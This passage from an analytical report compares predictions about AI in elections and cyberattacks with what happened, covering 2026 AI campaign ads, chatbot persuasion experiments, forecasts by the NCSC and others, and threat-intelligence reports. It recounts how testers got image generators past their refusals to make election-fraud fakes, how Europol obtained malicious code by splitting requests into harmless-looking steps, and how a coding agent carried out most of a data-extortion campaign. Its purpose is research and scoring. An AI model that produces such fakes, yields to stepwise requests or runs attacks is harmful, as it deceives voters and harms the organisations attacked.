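The project's researchers call the totals an undercount because editors can use AI in ways that viewers would not notice. The same must have been true in 2024, and the researchers may have searched more thoroughly in 2026, but no plausible change in method could produce a 3,000-fold increase.

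The $187 million is less than 2% of the approximately $10.8 billion that AdImpact had projected for the whole cycle. Senate candidates alone benefited from $463 million in ads in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). "AI ad" is also a broad category, which includes both a spot that uses an AI-generated handshake in place of stock footage and one that makes an opponent appear to say things they never said.

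The spending also mostly reflects the cost of distribution, not the price of AI. On the October figures, it averaged about $620,000 per video, and nearly all of that would have gone on showing the ad to people, whether or not AI had made it. The campaigns saved the cost of filming, but distribution cost as much as before.

#### What the ads contained

Some of the ads were clearly deepfakes. In March the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released one in which an artificial James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, speaks to the camera for more than a minute. CNN's Dale quoted an assessment that it was "hyper-realistic" apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia, made a video in which his opponent, Jon Ossoff, appears to say that he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram.

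Others made no attempt at realism. In January, Ken Paxton, Talarico's opponent, had used AI to show a Republican rival dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, in a video The Texas Tribune (2026) classed as low-tech. A conservative group's video showed Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. It drew millions of views, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). These videos belong with the obvious, hostile fakes that Daepp and colleagues had catalogued in India, which audiences enjoy even though they know the pictures are false.

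About seven in ten of the AI ads carried no disclosure, and disclosure may not do much anyway. The researcher Brennen told NPR that voters typically don't notice disclaimers in ads, and that lawmakers should worry about deception whatever tool produced it (Jackson, 2026). Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) reports that wording matters too, since people who saw Michigan's label, which says that an ad has been "manipulated", tended to suspect video editing rather than AI. If labels hurt the candidates who use them, as that headline suggests, campaigns have a good reason to leave them off wherever the law allows.

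#### Did the ads move voters?

The Republicans, who bought nine-tenths of the ads, lost badly in November, but that is weak evidence that the ads failed or backfired. The president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm since the Second World War, so the Republicans were likely to do badly with or without AI. The ads might have lost the party votes, or saved it a few, without visibly changing the national result.

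The useful comparison is between an AI ad and an ordinary attack ad with the same message and airtime. An overall election result doesn't provide that comparison, but a campaign could make it by showing the two versions to randomly chosen viewers.

Evidence from individual campaigns is limited. Jackson found in July that candidates who embraced AI had seen "mixed results". FiftyPlusOne, a polling website, speculated about Spencer Pratt's run for mayor of Los Angeles that AI videos mainly excite online supporters the candidate already has. The videos can bring in donations and followers from across the country, but people who live outside the city can't vote in its elections.

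Several people thought the ads could hurt the side that made them. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the left and right both distrust AI, and that Paxton would probably do better to rely on Talarico's real quotations. Republican operatives had warned of a backlash as early as April, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Democrats acted on the same idea, with Talarico running an ad that included the line "Made by humans, not AI", according to Shuham's *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026).

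Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that the video tools had existed for a couple of years, but that campaigns are slow to adopt new technology because they worry about how their own supporters will react. On this account, Republicans went first because praise from Trump and other leaders made their voters more likely to tolerate AI. If so, caution among campaign staff was much of what held AI back in 2024, and it gave way as soon as one party's leaders made AI respectable.

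Ridout also worried about voters who decide they can believe nothing. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that an ad may still affect people emotionally even when they recognise it as synthetic. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither has been quantified for 2026.

### How easily the image generators gave way

The Brennan Center, which in 2023 had expected familiar risks, tested AI tools between February and August 2026 and again in October. Its researchers first took false claims from the social media feeds of people who deny election results and put them to six chatbots. All six declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed, though they made some factual errors.

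The image, audio and video tools did much worse. Ahmed, one of the researchers, reports that every tool they tested produced convincing false material. The fakes included a person stuffing a drop box with postal ballots, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most of the chatbots then failed to identify the fakes, including some they had made themselves.

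Several of the refusals were easy to undo. Runway, a video and image company, produced the ballot-tampering scene the researchers requested but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Google's Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers gave it the image and asked. One version of ChatGPT would only produce a fake Homeland Security memo with a "fictional" watermark, but a faster version removed the watermark on request.

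In October the team repeated the image requests on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real safety improvements. It was apparently OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta's tool produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

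These tests show what a patient tester can get the tools to produce, not how many people asked for such content or whether anyone believed it. They still weaken the claim that refusals kept elections safe. The safeguards were already weak in 2024, as PolitiFact found with Meta's tool, and two years later most of the companies had done little to strengthen them.

Officials were not obviously better prepared either. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst, described a large gap in communication between AI companies and election offices at a meeting of researchers in Washington days before the midterms. She said that even offices with access to AI often lacked the skills and time to use it well.

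### Chatbots that argue

The persuasion research that reassured sceptics was about messages that people receive passively. Sam Altman had worried about machines that talk with voters one at a time, and researchers had tested that idea on a large scale by the end of 2025.

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. The US experiment had 2,306 participants and took place about two months before the 2024 vote. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video ads tested in earlier presidential elections. The chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and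 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments on what makes language models persuasive, covering 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point, so Altman seems to have been right about conversation and mostly wrong about personalization. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Between 36%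 and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

This doesn't show that a chatbot can swing an election. The participants were paid to take part, and they read what the chatbot wrote. Nobody was arguing the other side in the same week, as a rival campaign would. The effect was also much smaller in the United States, where most people had settled views of both candidates, than in Canada or Poland.

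Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues examined this gap in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025). Kalla also co-wrote the study that put the average effect of campaign contact at zero. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign ads among people exposed to them. Including the cost of getting voters' attention, the team estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. But a campaign can easily buy another million ad views, while it has no comparable way to get another million people to talk to a chatbot.

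#### How many voters asked

Only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to Pew Research Center data that Bode and Groome cite. People also asked for facts, such as the election date, much more often than for advice on whom to vote for. Chatbot use may vary a good deal between countries. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for political information in the week before the 2024 general election.

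Multiplying reach by effect gives a rough upper limit on how far chatbots could shift an election. Suppose 8% of voters use a chatbot, half of them support candidate B, and every chatbot argues for candidate A and wins over 10% of those B supporters, the Canadian and Polish figure. Then 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.4% of all voters switch, and the gap between the candidates moves by 0.8 points. Much of that shift would fade within a month. If 30% of voters used chatbots, the gap would move by three points, enough to decide many elections.

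The calculation holds only if every chatbot pushes the same candidate, and no popular chatbot openly pushes one. So the risk depends on someone who controls a widely used chatbot tilting it toward a candidate, or on campaigns finding a way to start conversations themselves. Campaigns are trying to do this, and KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that candidates already use AI for personalised outreach.

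For now, chatbots' unintentional errors may matter more than persuasion. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, found that chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible were mostly accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If the 8% of adults who consulted a chatbot had each asked one such question, more than a million would have received a wrong answer, though some would have caught the mistake. Hardly any of the 2023 warnings mentioned this kind of error.

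### Which explanations survive

Immature tools and reluctant campaigns explain well why so little AI appeared in 2024, but these reasons had largely stopped applying by 2026. The artificial look of the early fakes, which some people found reassuring, lasted only about two years. A forecast like Eric Schmidt's would have done well if it had been about 2026 and had said "common in Republican advertising" instead of "awash".

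The weak-persuasion explanation has held up better, at least for advertisements and posts. Nobody has shown that the new ads moved more votes than ordinary ones would have, but few people have measured this, so the explanation has not been tested much. It looks weakest for conversations with AI, where experiments found effects several times larger than those of ads.

Outsiders still can't easily reach voters on their own, as the Iranians' reliance on other people's newspapers suggests. This did not stop a party with money, and a chatbot company already has an audience. If conversational persuasion ever becomes important in elections, it will probably be through a well-funded party or a chatbot company.

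The cheap-fake explanation is plausible for 2026 but unproven. Many of the AI ads did what actors, editors and cartoonists used to do, and an impressionist could have voiced Collins's invented quotation. But showing that AI merely replaced older deception would require a count of all misleading ads in both cycles, and the Wesleyan totals cover only those that used AI.

Precautions are the general explanation with the least evidence. The number of states with laws rose from 16 to at least 29, but spending on AI ads multiplied over the same period. The image generators' safeguards were easy to get around, and federal agencies had given up much of the work they did in 2024. Some precautions may still have helped in particular cases. Fast debunking could have limited the effect of the Irish video, and the penalties for the New Hampshire calls may have discouraged imitators, although the man behind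 the calls has paid very little.

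## What was predicted about AI and cyberattacks?

Predictions about AI and cyberattacks were mostly more careful than those about elections. Most forecasters expected AI to help criminals do familiar things faster, and the experts who addressed fully automated hacking thought it would probably not arrive within two years. Britain's NCSC attached a defined probability word to most of its main judgements. Vaguely defined events make these predictions harder to score than missing probabilities do. For example, "more effective phishing" means more effective than it would have been without AI, which is hard to measure.

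### First reactions to ChatGPT

In January 2023, BlackBerry, a former phone maker that by then sold security software, surveyed 1,500 IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in North America, Australia and the UK. According to BlackBerry's *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* (2023), 51% predicted a successful cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT" in less than a year, and 78% within two years. BlackBerry also announced at the time that 48% of the 500 British respondents, polled by OnePoll, expected one within a year.

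These are shares of respondents, not probabilities, but they are more useful than most survey figures of the period because they include a time limit. If just over half chose "less than a year", the typical respondent's best guess was late 2023 or January 2024. The event is defined much less clearly. Criminals seldom reveal which software wrote an email, and victims can't tell by reading it, so whether an attack counts as "credited" depends on whose attribution is accepted. A security company's blog post might be enough, or it might take a police investigation.

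Shishir Singh, the chief technology officer of BlackBerry's cybersecurity business, wrote that 78% of those surveyed thought such an attack would "certainly occur within two years", although respondents who picked a date were not necessarily certain of it. The survey also found that 82% would consider investing in AI-driven security within two years. Singh welcomed this as a move from "obsolete" products, which recognise known malicious software, towards "AI-driven endpoint protection", which BlackBerry sold.

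Europol, the EU's police agency, which had no product to sell, held workshops in which experts looked for criminal uses of ChatGPT, and published the results in *ChatGPT* (2023). Every misuse they found with GPT-3.5 also worked with GPT-4, released the same month as the report, and some of the answers were more advanced. Users could get around the safeguards on malicious code by asking for it one harmless-looking step at a time. Europol accepted that all the information was already freely available online, but thought a chatbot made it much easier to find and follow.

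Europol wrote that criminals could now produce phishing and online fraud faster, more convincingly and at "significantly increased scale". It saw a "grim outlook" for AI-written malicious code because of "inevitable improvements" in the coming years, and thought that "dark LLMs", chatbots built without safeguards, might become an important criminal business. It gave no dates or probabilities. Most of its claims are about what criminals could do, so they would be true even if no criminal did it. The same is true of the US Homeland Security claim about "opportunities" for election interference. Europol also wrote that malicious actors had quickly used ChatGPT to make malware, but its example was a demonstration by researchers at the security company Check Point.

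### What a security company forecast for 2024

Google Cloud sells security software and investigates break-ins through its subsidiary Mandiant. Its *Cybersecurity Forecast 2024*, published in November 2023, predicted that attackers would use generative AI in phishing emails, text messages, and faked voices and video. Spelling and grammar mistakes would be harder to spot, and attackers with a list of names and job titles could send each person a convincing, tailored message. The forecast also predicted that criminals would increasingly sell access to language models on underground forums, as they already sold ransomware.

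Google's forecasters used "will" for almost every claim and gave no probabilities or numbers. They preferred the word "forecast" to "prediction" because they were extending trends they could already see, which made the forecast less likely to be wrong but also less informative. They also pointed out that an attacker may not need a malicious model, since asking a chatbot to draft an invoice reminder is not suspicious. If that is right, much of the activity they predicted would leave no trace that could be counted.

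The same document predicted that customers would "demand an integrated ecosystem" for security and that AI would bring one of the bigger transformations in defence. Google sold products for both, and a security company could lose customers by missing a threat but loses little by overstating one. That incentive doesn't make the forecast wrong, and people who investigate break-ins know things that outsiders don't.

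The most-quoted survey of the following winter, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2024* (2024), was also produced with a consulting firm, Accenture, which has a large security business. It asked whether generative AI would give the overall advantage to attackers or defenders over the next two years. Of the respondents, 55.9% chose attackers, 8.9% chose defenders, and 35.1% expected the balance to stay the same. The survey didn't define "overall advantage", so two respondents could agree on every fact about 2025 and still disagree about which side had the advantage.

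### Those who expected little change

Some of the calmest predictions came from people with good access to evidence about attackers. Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, discussed ChatGPT at CSIS, a Washington think tank, in April 2023. In CSIS's *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA's Rob Joyce*, he said it would not automate all attacks within a year, or find every zero-day (a software flaw for which no fix exists) in a program. He said a "super AI hacking" system would certainly not replace human hackers in the near term, but hackers who used AI would do better than those who didn't.

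A fair reading of the denial is that no AI system would do a hacker's whole job. Taken literally, it was too easy to get right, because hardly anyone thought AI would automate *all* attacks within a year. The same month, at the RSA security conference in San Francisco, Joyce predicted that in a year there would be "a bunch of examples" of attackers using AI successfully, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. This prediction of use, with a deadline of April 2024, is clearer than most.

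Cantos, Riddell and Revelli (2023) gave Mandiant's view that August in *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited*. They found that attackers' use of AI was limited, mainly to social engineering, and wrote that it "may remain so in the near term". They also expected generative AI to speed up attackers' adoption of AI. They gave no date for either prediction, and almost any outcome would be consistent with both.

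In December 2023, Mandiant's Andrew Kopcienski said not to expect generative AI to create malware as soon as 2024, according to Crouse's *Google Cloud’s Cybersecurity Predictions of 2024 and Look Back at 2023*. He called AI "not an overwhelming revolution" in the threats it posed and advised security staff to "remain grounded". But he was "very concerned" about AI-assisted disinformation in the 2024 election.

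Kopcienski's prediction about malware seems to contradict Europol, whose experts had already got ChatGPT to write basic malicious scripts. But they probably meant different things by AI-written malware. The term could cover a script that a beginner gets from a chatbot, or only a new and effective program that AI produces without a skilled programmer, which is a much bigger step. Scoring Kopcienski's claim requires choosing between these meanings.

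### The UK government's paper of October 2023

The British government published several papers before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. One of them, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, used the same probability yardstick as the intelligence agencies. It predicted that by 2025 generative AI would be "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones", but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats.

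The comparison is only about which outcome is more probable, and both could happen. The paper also predicted some new vulnerabilities, for instance where companies built AI into important systems. It said unanticipated threats were almost certain to emerge, a prediction that would be very hard to get wrong.

The paper also rated it almost certain that generative AI would let less sophisticated attackers carry out "previously unattainable attacks", and highly likely that criminals' use of it would make scams, fraud and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated. It predicted that criminals would adopt the technology at about the same rate as everybody else, a modest and sensible benchmark that few other forecasters used.

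The paper called it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. On the yardstick, that meant odds of roughly three in ten for something Joyce had ruled out for the near term. A casual reader would probably have taken the word to mean much lower odds. The time limit is also imprecise, because the paper looks ahead "to 2025" in some places and over "the next 18 months" in others, which would end in April 2025.

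### The NCSC's assessment of January 2024

The NCSC published the most detailed of these forecasts on 24 January 2024. It drew on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources, and covered the two years to January 2026. Its main judgement was that AI "will almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". On the yardstick, "almost certainly" is about 0.97, which here is the probability that both volume and impact increase.

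"The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat", a 2024 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, predicted that the threat would come from the "evolution and enhancement" of existing methods. AI would almost certainly make both phishing and the research that precedes an attack more effective and harder to detect. AI-written messages would lack the language mistakes that often reveal a scam. Attacks would also almost certainly have a greater impact, because after a break-in attackers could search stolen files faster, pick out the valuable ones and use the data to train better AI.

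The NCSC reasoned that ransomware gangs often get into networks through phishing, that AI improves phishing, and that AI would therefore "likely contribute" to the global ransomware threat. "Likely" here means a probability of about 0.65, and the forecast was easy to meet, since a few gangs writing better emails would count as a contribution even if police were reducing ransomware overall. In its press release that day, the NCSC made a firmer claim about a bigger event. The headline was "Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI", and the sentence about contribution omitted "likely". In the same release, the agency's chief executive, Lindy Cameron, called AI's use in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary".

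The NCSC thought that more sophisticated uses of AI were highly likely to be limited to groups with good training data, expertise and money, and that "more advanced uses" were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". Taken literally, this means a probability of about 0.30 that such uses would be realised in the eleven months after publication. The NCSC didn't list them, though one passage describes AI that could generate malware able to evade security filters if trained on good enough examples. It saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states already had enough malware to train such an AI.

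The assessment's boldest prediction is that, through 2025, AI "will make it difficult for everyone", however much they know about security, to judge whether an email or a password reset request is genuine. The prediction has no qualifier such as "likely". Researchers could test it, unlike most of the assessment's other judgements, by showing people real and fake messages.

#### Who would gain, and at which stage

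The NCSC also estimated the uplift, or extra capability, that AI would give three kinds of attacker over the two years. Its estimates cover the stages of a typical break-in. Reconnaissance is research on the target, lateral movement is spreading from the first compromised computer to others on the network, and exfiltration is copying data out. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

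| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Phishing, password theft and other social engineering | Malware and exploits | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Uplift |
| Capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Moderate | Uplift | Minimal | Minimal | Uplift |
| Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant, from a low base | Moderate, from a low base | None | Uplift |

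The grades, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so "uplift" alone means more than "moderate uplift". The grades have no units, so "significant uplift" could mean that novices catch twice as many victims, or that they catch a few where they used to catch none. The phrase "from a low base" suggests the latter.

The table also conflicts with the surrounding text by giving novices a moderate uplift in malware and exploits. According to the text, any limited uplift in those areas is highly likely to be restricted to attackers who are already capable. The table's rating may refer to novices who buy ready-made tools, since the NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled ones. If so, a beginner who used AI to write working malware without other help would be evidence against the text but not the table.

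#### The assumption

The NCSC assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years. It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. It warned that a breakthrough could matter a great deal for malware and zero-day exploits, and that readers should therefore keep the assumption under review.

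The NCSC stated its assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in AI. This was good practice, and hardly any other forecaster did it. A real breakthrough before January 2026 would therefore have made the judgements inapplicable, not wrong. But the NCSC gave no test for a "significant breakthrough". If AI had started finding zero-days in large numbers in 2025, people could have disagreed about whether that was a breakthrough or steady progress the NCSC should have foreseen. Rapid progress would also make a rise in attacks more likely, so it could excuse the NCSC for wrongly judging a development "unlikely", but not for wrongly judging that attacks would "almost certainly increase".

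### What changed by May 2025

On 7 May 2025 the NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the successor to its 2024 assessment. The agency again expected AI to improve existing methods more than it created new ones, and again thought it almost certain that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. In the detailed text, though, it called the increase in volume and impact only "highly likely", or about 0.85, compared with "almost certainly" in 2024.

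The biggest change in the NCSC's forecasts from 2024 to 2025 was its greater concern about software flaws. In 2024 it expected the most trouble from phishing and other social engineering, and said that finding flaws would "continue to rely on human expertise". In 2025 it judged that the most significant development would highly likely be AI that helps attackers find flaws and write exploits for them. A single exploit can work against every organisation that has not installed the fix, whereas each phishing email has to fool someone. The time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. If defences failed to keep up, it saw a realistic possibility (about 0.45) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

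In its newer assessment, the NCSC dropped the assumption about transformative AI and wrote instead, "Technical surprise is likely." This is a more honest description of the field, but nobody could score it because the NCSC didn't say what would count as a surprise. The NCSC also dropped the uplift table, which makes the newer assessment harder to check against particular kinds of attacker. It added attacks on AI systems themselves, which the 2024 assessment had excluded. Companies were connecting these systems to their data and equipment, and attackers could take them over with methods such as prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the AI reads.

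The forecast about automation matters most for later events. The NCSC called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely to 2027, and wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". The government's 2023 paper had also called fully automated hacking by 2025 unlikely. The NCSC gave the same odds for a deadline about two years later, but the event it described is harder to achieve, because the attack has to be advanced as well as automated from start to finish.

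The score could depend on two details of the wording. "To 2027" might mean up to the first day of that year or the last. The *development* of such attacks, read literally, includes a system that researchers build and test in a laboratory. But the sentence about skilled attackers suggests that the NCSC meant development by real criminals and spies.

### The register

The table lists the predictions by date. For forecasters who used the UK yardstick, it gives the midpoint of the range, and for the others it gives the wording or the share of respondents. The levels are the same four used for the election claims. None of these forecasters predicted disruption as such.

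| Date | Who | Claim | Horizon | Probability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2023 | BlackBerry survey | Successful attack credited to ChatGPT | One year; two years | None; 51% and 78% of respondents | Use |
| March 2023 | Europol | Criminals can phish faster and on a larger scale | None | None | Below use |
| March 2023 | Europol | "Dark LLMs" become an important criminal business | None | "May" | Scale |
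| April 2023 | Rob Joyce | AI does not replace hackers | "Near term" | "Certainly not" | Use, not expected |
| April 2023 | Rob Joyce | Several examples of successful attacks using AI | April 2024 | "I think" | Use |
| Aug 2023 | Cantos and colleagues | Attackers' use of AI stays limited | "Near term" | "May" | Scale, not expected |
| Oct 2023 | UK government | AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | 2025 | "More likely" | Use |
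| Oct 2023 | UK government | Less skilled attackers carry out attacks once beyond them | 2025 | Almost certain, about 0.97 | Effect |
| Oct 2023 | UK government | Scams, fraud and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated | 2025 | Highly likely, about 0.85 | Effect |
| Oct 2023 | UK government | Fully automated hacking | 2025 | Unlikely, about 0.30 | Use |
| Nov 2023 | Google Cloud | AI phishing at scale, language models sold to criminals | 2024 | "Will" | Scale |
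| Dec 2023 | Andrew Kopcienski | No AI-created malware yet | 2024 | None | Use, not expected |
| Jan 2024 | World Economic Forum survey | Generative AI favours attackers overall | Two years | None; 55.9% of respondents | Effect |
| Jan 2024 | NCSC | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Jan 2026 | Almost certain, about 0.97 | Effect |
| Jan 2024 | NCSC | Reconnaissance and phishing more effective and harder to detect | Jan 2026 | Almost certain, about 0.97 | Effect |
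| Jan 2024 | NCSC | AI contributes to the ransomware threat | Jan 2026 | Likely, about 0.65 | Effect |
| Jan 2024 | NCSC | Sophisticated uses confined to well-resourced groups | Jan 2026 | Highly likely, about 0.85 | Use |
| Jan 2024 | NCSC | "More advanced uses" arrive | Before 2025 | Unlikely, about 0.30 | Use |
| Jan 2024 | NCSC | Criminal markets offer improved AI-enabled tools | "2025 and beyond" | Almost certain, about 0.97 | Use |
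| May 2025 | NCSC | AI makes attacks more frequent and intense | 2027 | Almost certain, about 0.97 | Effect |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Finding and exploiting software flaws is AI's most significant cyber development | 2027 | Highly likely, about 0.85 | Use |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Critical systems more vulnerable if defences lag | 2027 | Realistic possibility, about 0.45 | Effect |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | 2027 | Unlikely, about 0.30 | Use |

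## How did attackers use AI, according to those who track them?

In 2024, hackers mostly used chatbots as office workers did, to look things up, translate, draft emails and fix code. In 2025, investigators began to find cases in which AI carried out much of a break-in, and in November 2026 Google described a system that wrote and launched attacks without a person directing each step. Most of the evidence comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which a company or agency describes what it has seen attackers do. The most detailed reports come from companies that sell AI, security products or both, and each company sees only part of the activity.

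### How investigators find out

An AI company can check what people ask its models, but it needs a reason to look at a particular account. For the first major report, in February 2024, that reason came from Microsoft, which was already tracking more than 300 hacking groups, including 160 linked to states and 50 ransomware gangs. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), its analysts collected signs of AI use from infrastructure they knew such groups controlled and passed them to OpenAI, which closed the matching accounts. This method works for established groups but would have missed a beginner Microsoft wasn't already tracking.

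OpenAI found some attackers through tips. *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) describes a suspected Chinese group that OpenAI discovered after an outside security team noticed malicious emails the group had sent to OpenAI employees. Another tip led to accounts that appeared to belong to CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group known for attacking water and energy equipment.

OpenAI sees attackers at what it calls an intermediate stage, after they have set up email and social media accounts but before they release a finished message or program. It can therefore tell that somebody wanted help with a phishing email, but usually not whether anyone fell for it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share of the activity in a "gray zone", where requests to translate a text or modify some code could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

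Investigators hired after a break-in, such as those at Mandiant, see damage that an AI company cannot. But they can seldom tell from the traces on a victim's computers whether a person or a chatbot wrote the attacker's code.

Researchers also find attackers' tools, sometimes on servers carelessly left open to the internet. These finds can reveal AI use that no AI company could monitor, but they can also be misleading. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study.

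The largest gap in this tracking is probably the use of open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without any company seeing the requests. Attackers also divide their work among several companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes operators, apparently in China, who used or tried to use both OpenAI's models and those of another American lab, so each lab would have seen only the requests sent to its own models.

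Publishers then choose what to release. A company that sells a chatbot wants to show that it catches abuse and that its product gives criminals little help, though it may also benefit from a reputation for very powerful models. Security companies have the same reason to overstate threats in these reports as in their forecasts. Google sells both kinds of product, so it has all these interests. Companies often have good reasons to leave out victims' names and technical details, but omitting them leaves outsiders little to check.

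### 2024: help with routine work

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's services. Two were Chinese, one was Iranian, one was North Korean and one was Russian. The Russian group, a military intelligence unit that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, asked about satellite communications and radar and sought help with basic scripts. The North Korean group looked for experts on defence in the region and drafted text probably meant for phishing those experts. The Iranian group had the model write phishing emails, including one that posed as a message from an international development agency and one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built.

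Microsoft wrote that attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool" and that its research with OpenAI had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) agrees, and adds that the cases were consistent with earlier tests in which GPT-4 offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of tools without AI. OpenAI also said it could not stop every instance of misuse.

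Neither company claimed to have measured how common such use was. Microsoft chose the five groups as examples of behaviour it wanted defenders to recognise, so they do not show what share of the 160 state groups it tracked used chatbots.

By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year, counting both hacking and influence operations. Its case studies include three hacking groups. A suspected Chinese group asked about known software flaws, sought help with code and requested variations on a fake job offer. CyberAv3ngers asked for the default passwords of industrial equipment, information OpenAI compared to what an attacker would previously have found with a search engine. A third group used ChatGPT to debug its code. OpenAI said it had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create substantially new malware.

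The CyberAv3ngers case shows how easily a reader could overrate AI's role. The group had already compromised equipment at a Pennsylvania water authority in November 2023, and OpenAI links it to an attack that cut off water in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days that December. OpenAI says such campaigns often rely on weak or default passwords. A group that can disrupt a water supply this way is dangerous even without a chatbot, and its use of ChatGPT reveals little about how it did the damage.

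Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) is the most thorough study from this period. Google's analysts examined what state-backed groups they already tracked had typed into the Gemini web app, using both human review and AI-assisted analysis. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, they did this during 2024. They found Gemini users in groups from more than 20 countries. Iranian groups used Gemini most. More than ten of them were active, and one, which ran phishing campaigns, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian use.

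Google concluded that attackers were becoming more productive but were not yet developing novel capabilities. It compared Gemini's value for skilled hackers to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that both security testers and criminals use. Less skilled attackers could use Gemini to learn and to build tools faster. Attempts to get round Gemini's safeguards were crude, mostly copied from public web pages, and failed.

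The failed attempts make the finding less reassuring. If Gemini refused the most dangerous requests, Google's records would show attackers getting only routine help from it, and those who wanted more had a reason to use other tools. Google also found limited use by Russian state groups, which may have had little interest in AI or may have avoided sharing their plans with an American company.

### 2025: AI does more of the attack

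#### An extortion campaign run through a coding agent

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a hacker had stolen data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it. The hacker used Claude Code, an AI coding agent that runs commands, reads the results and decides on the next step. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) called the case "vibe hacking". According to The Japan Times (2025), the victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

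Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person could now do what might once have needed a team of skilled people, and that Claude had executed the operation "end-to-end" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*). "End-to-end" describes the range of tasks Claude did. A person still started the campaign and stood to collect the money.

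The evidence of what Claude did is unusually good because an agent's instructions and actions pass through the company's systems. When a chatbot only answers a question about passwords, the attacker does the rest in private. The evidence of how much Claude added to the attacker's abilities is weaker. Extortionists could steal and sort files before AI agents existed, and nobody knows how many of the 17 organisations this person could have broken into alone. Even if all 17 had paid the highest amount demanded of any of them, the total would have been $8.5 million, a modest sum by the standards of cybercrime.

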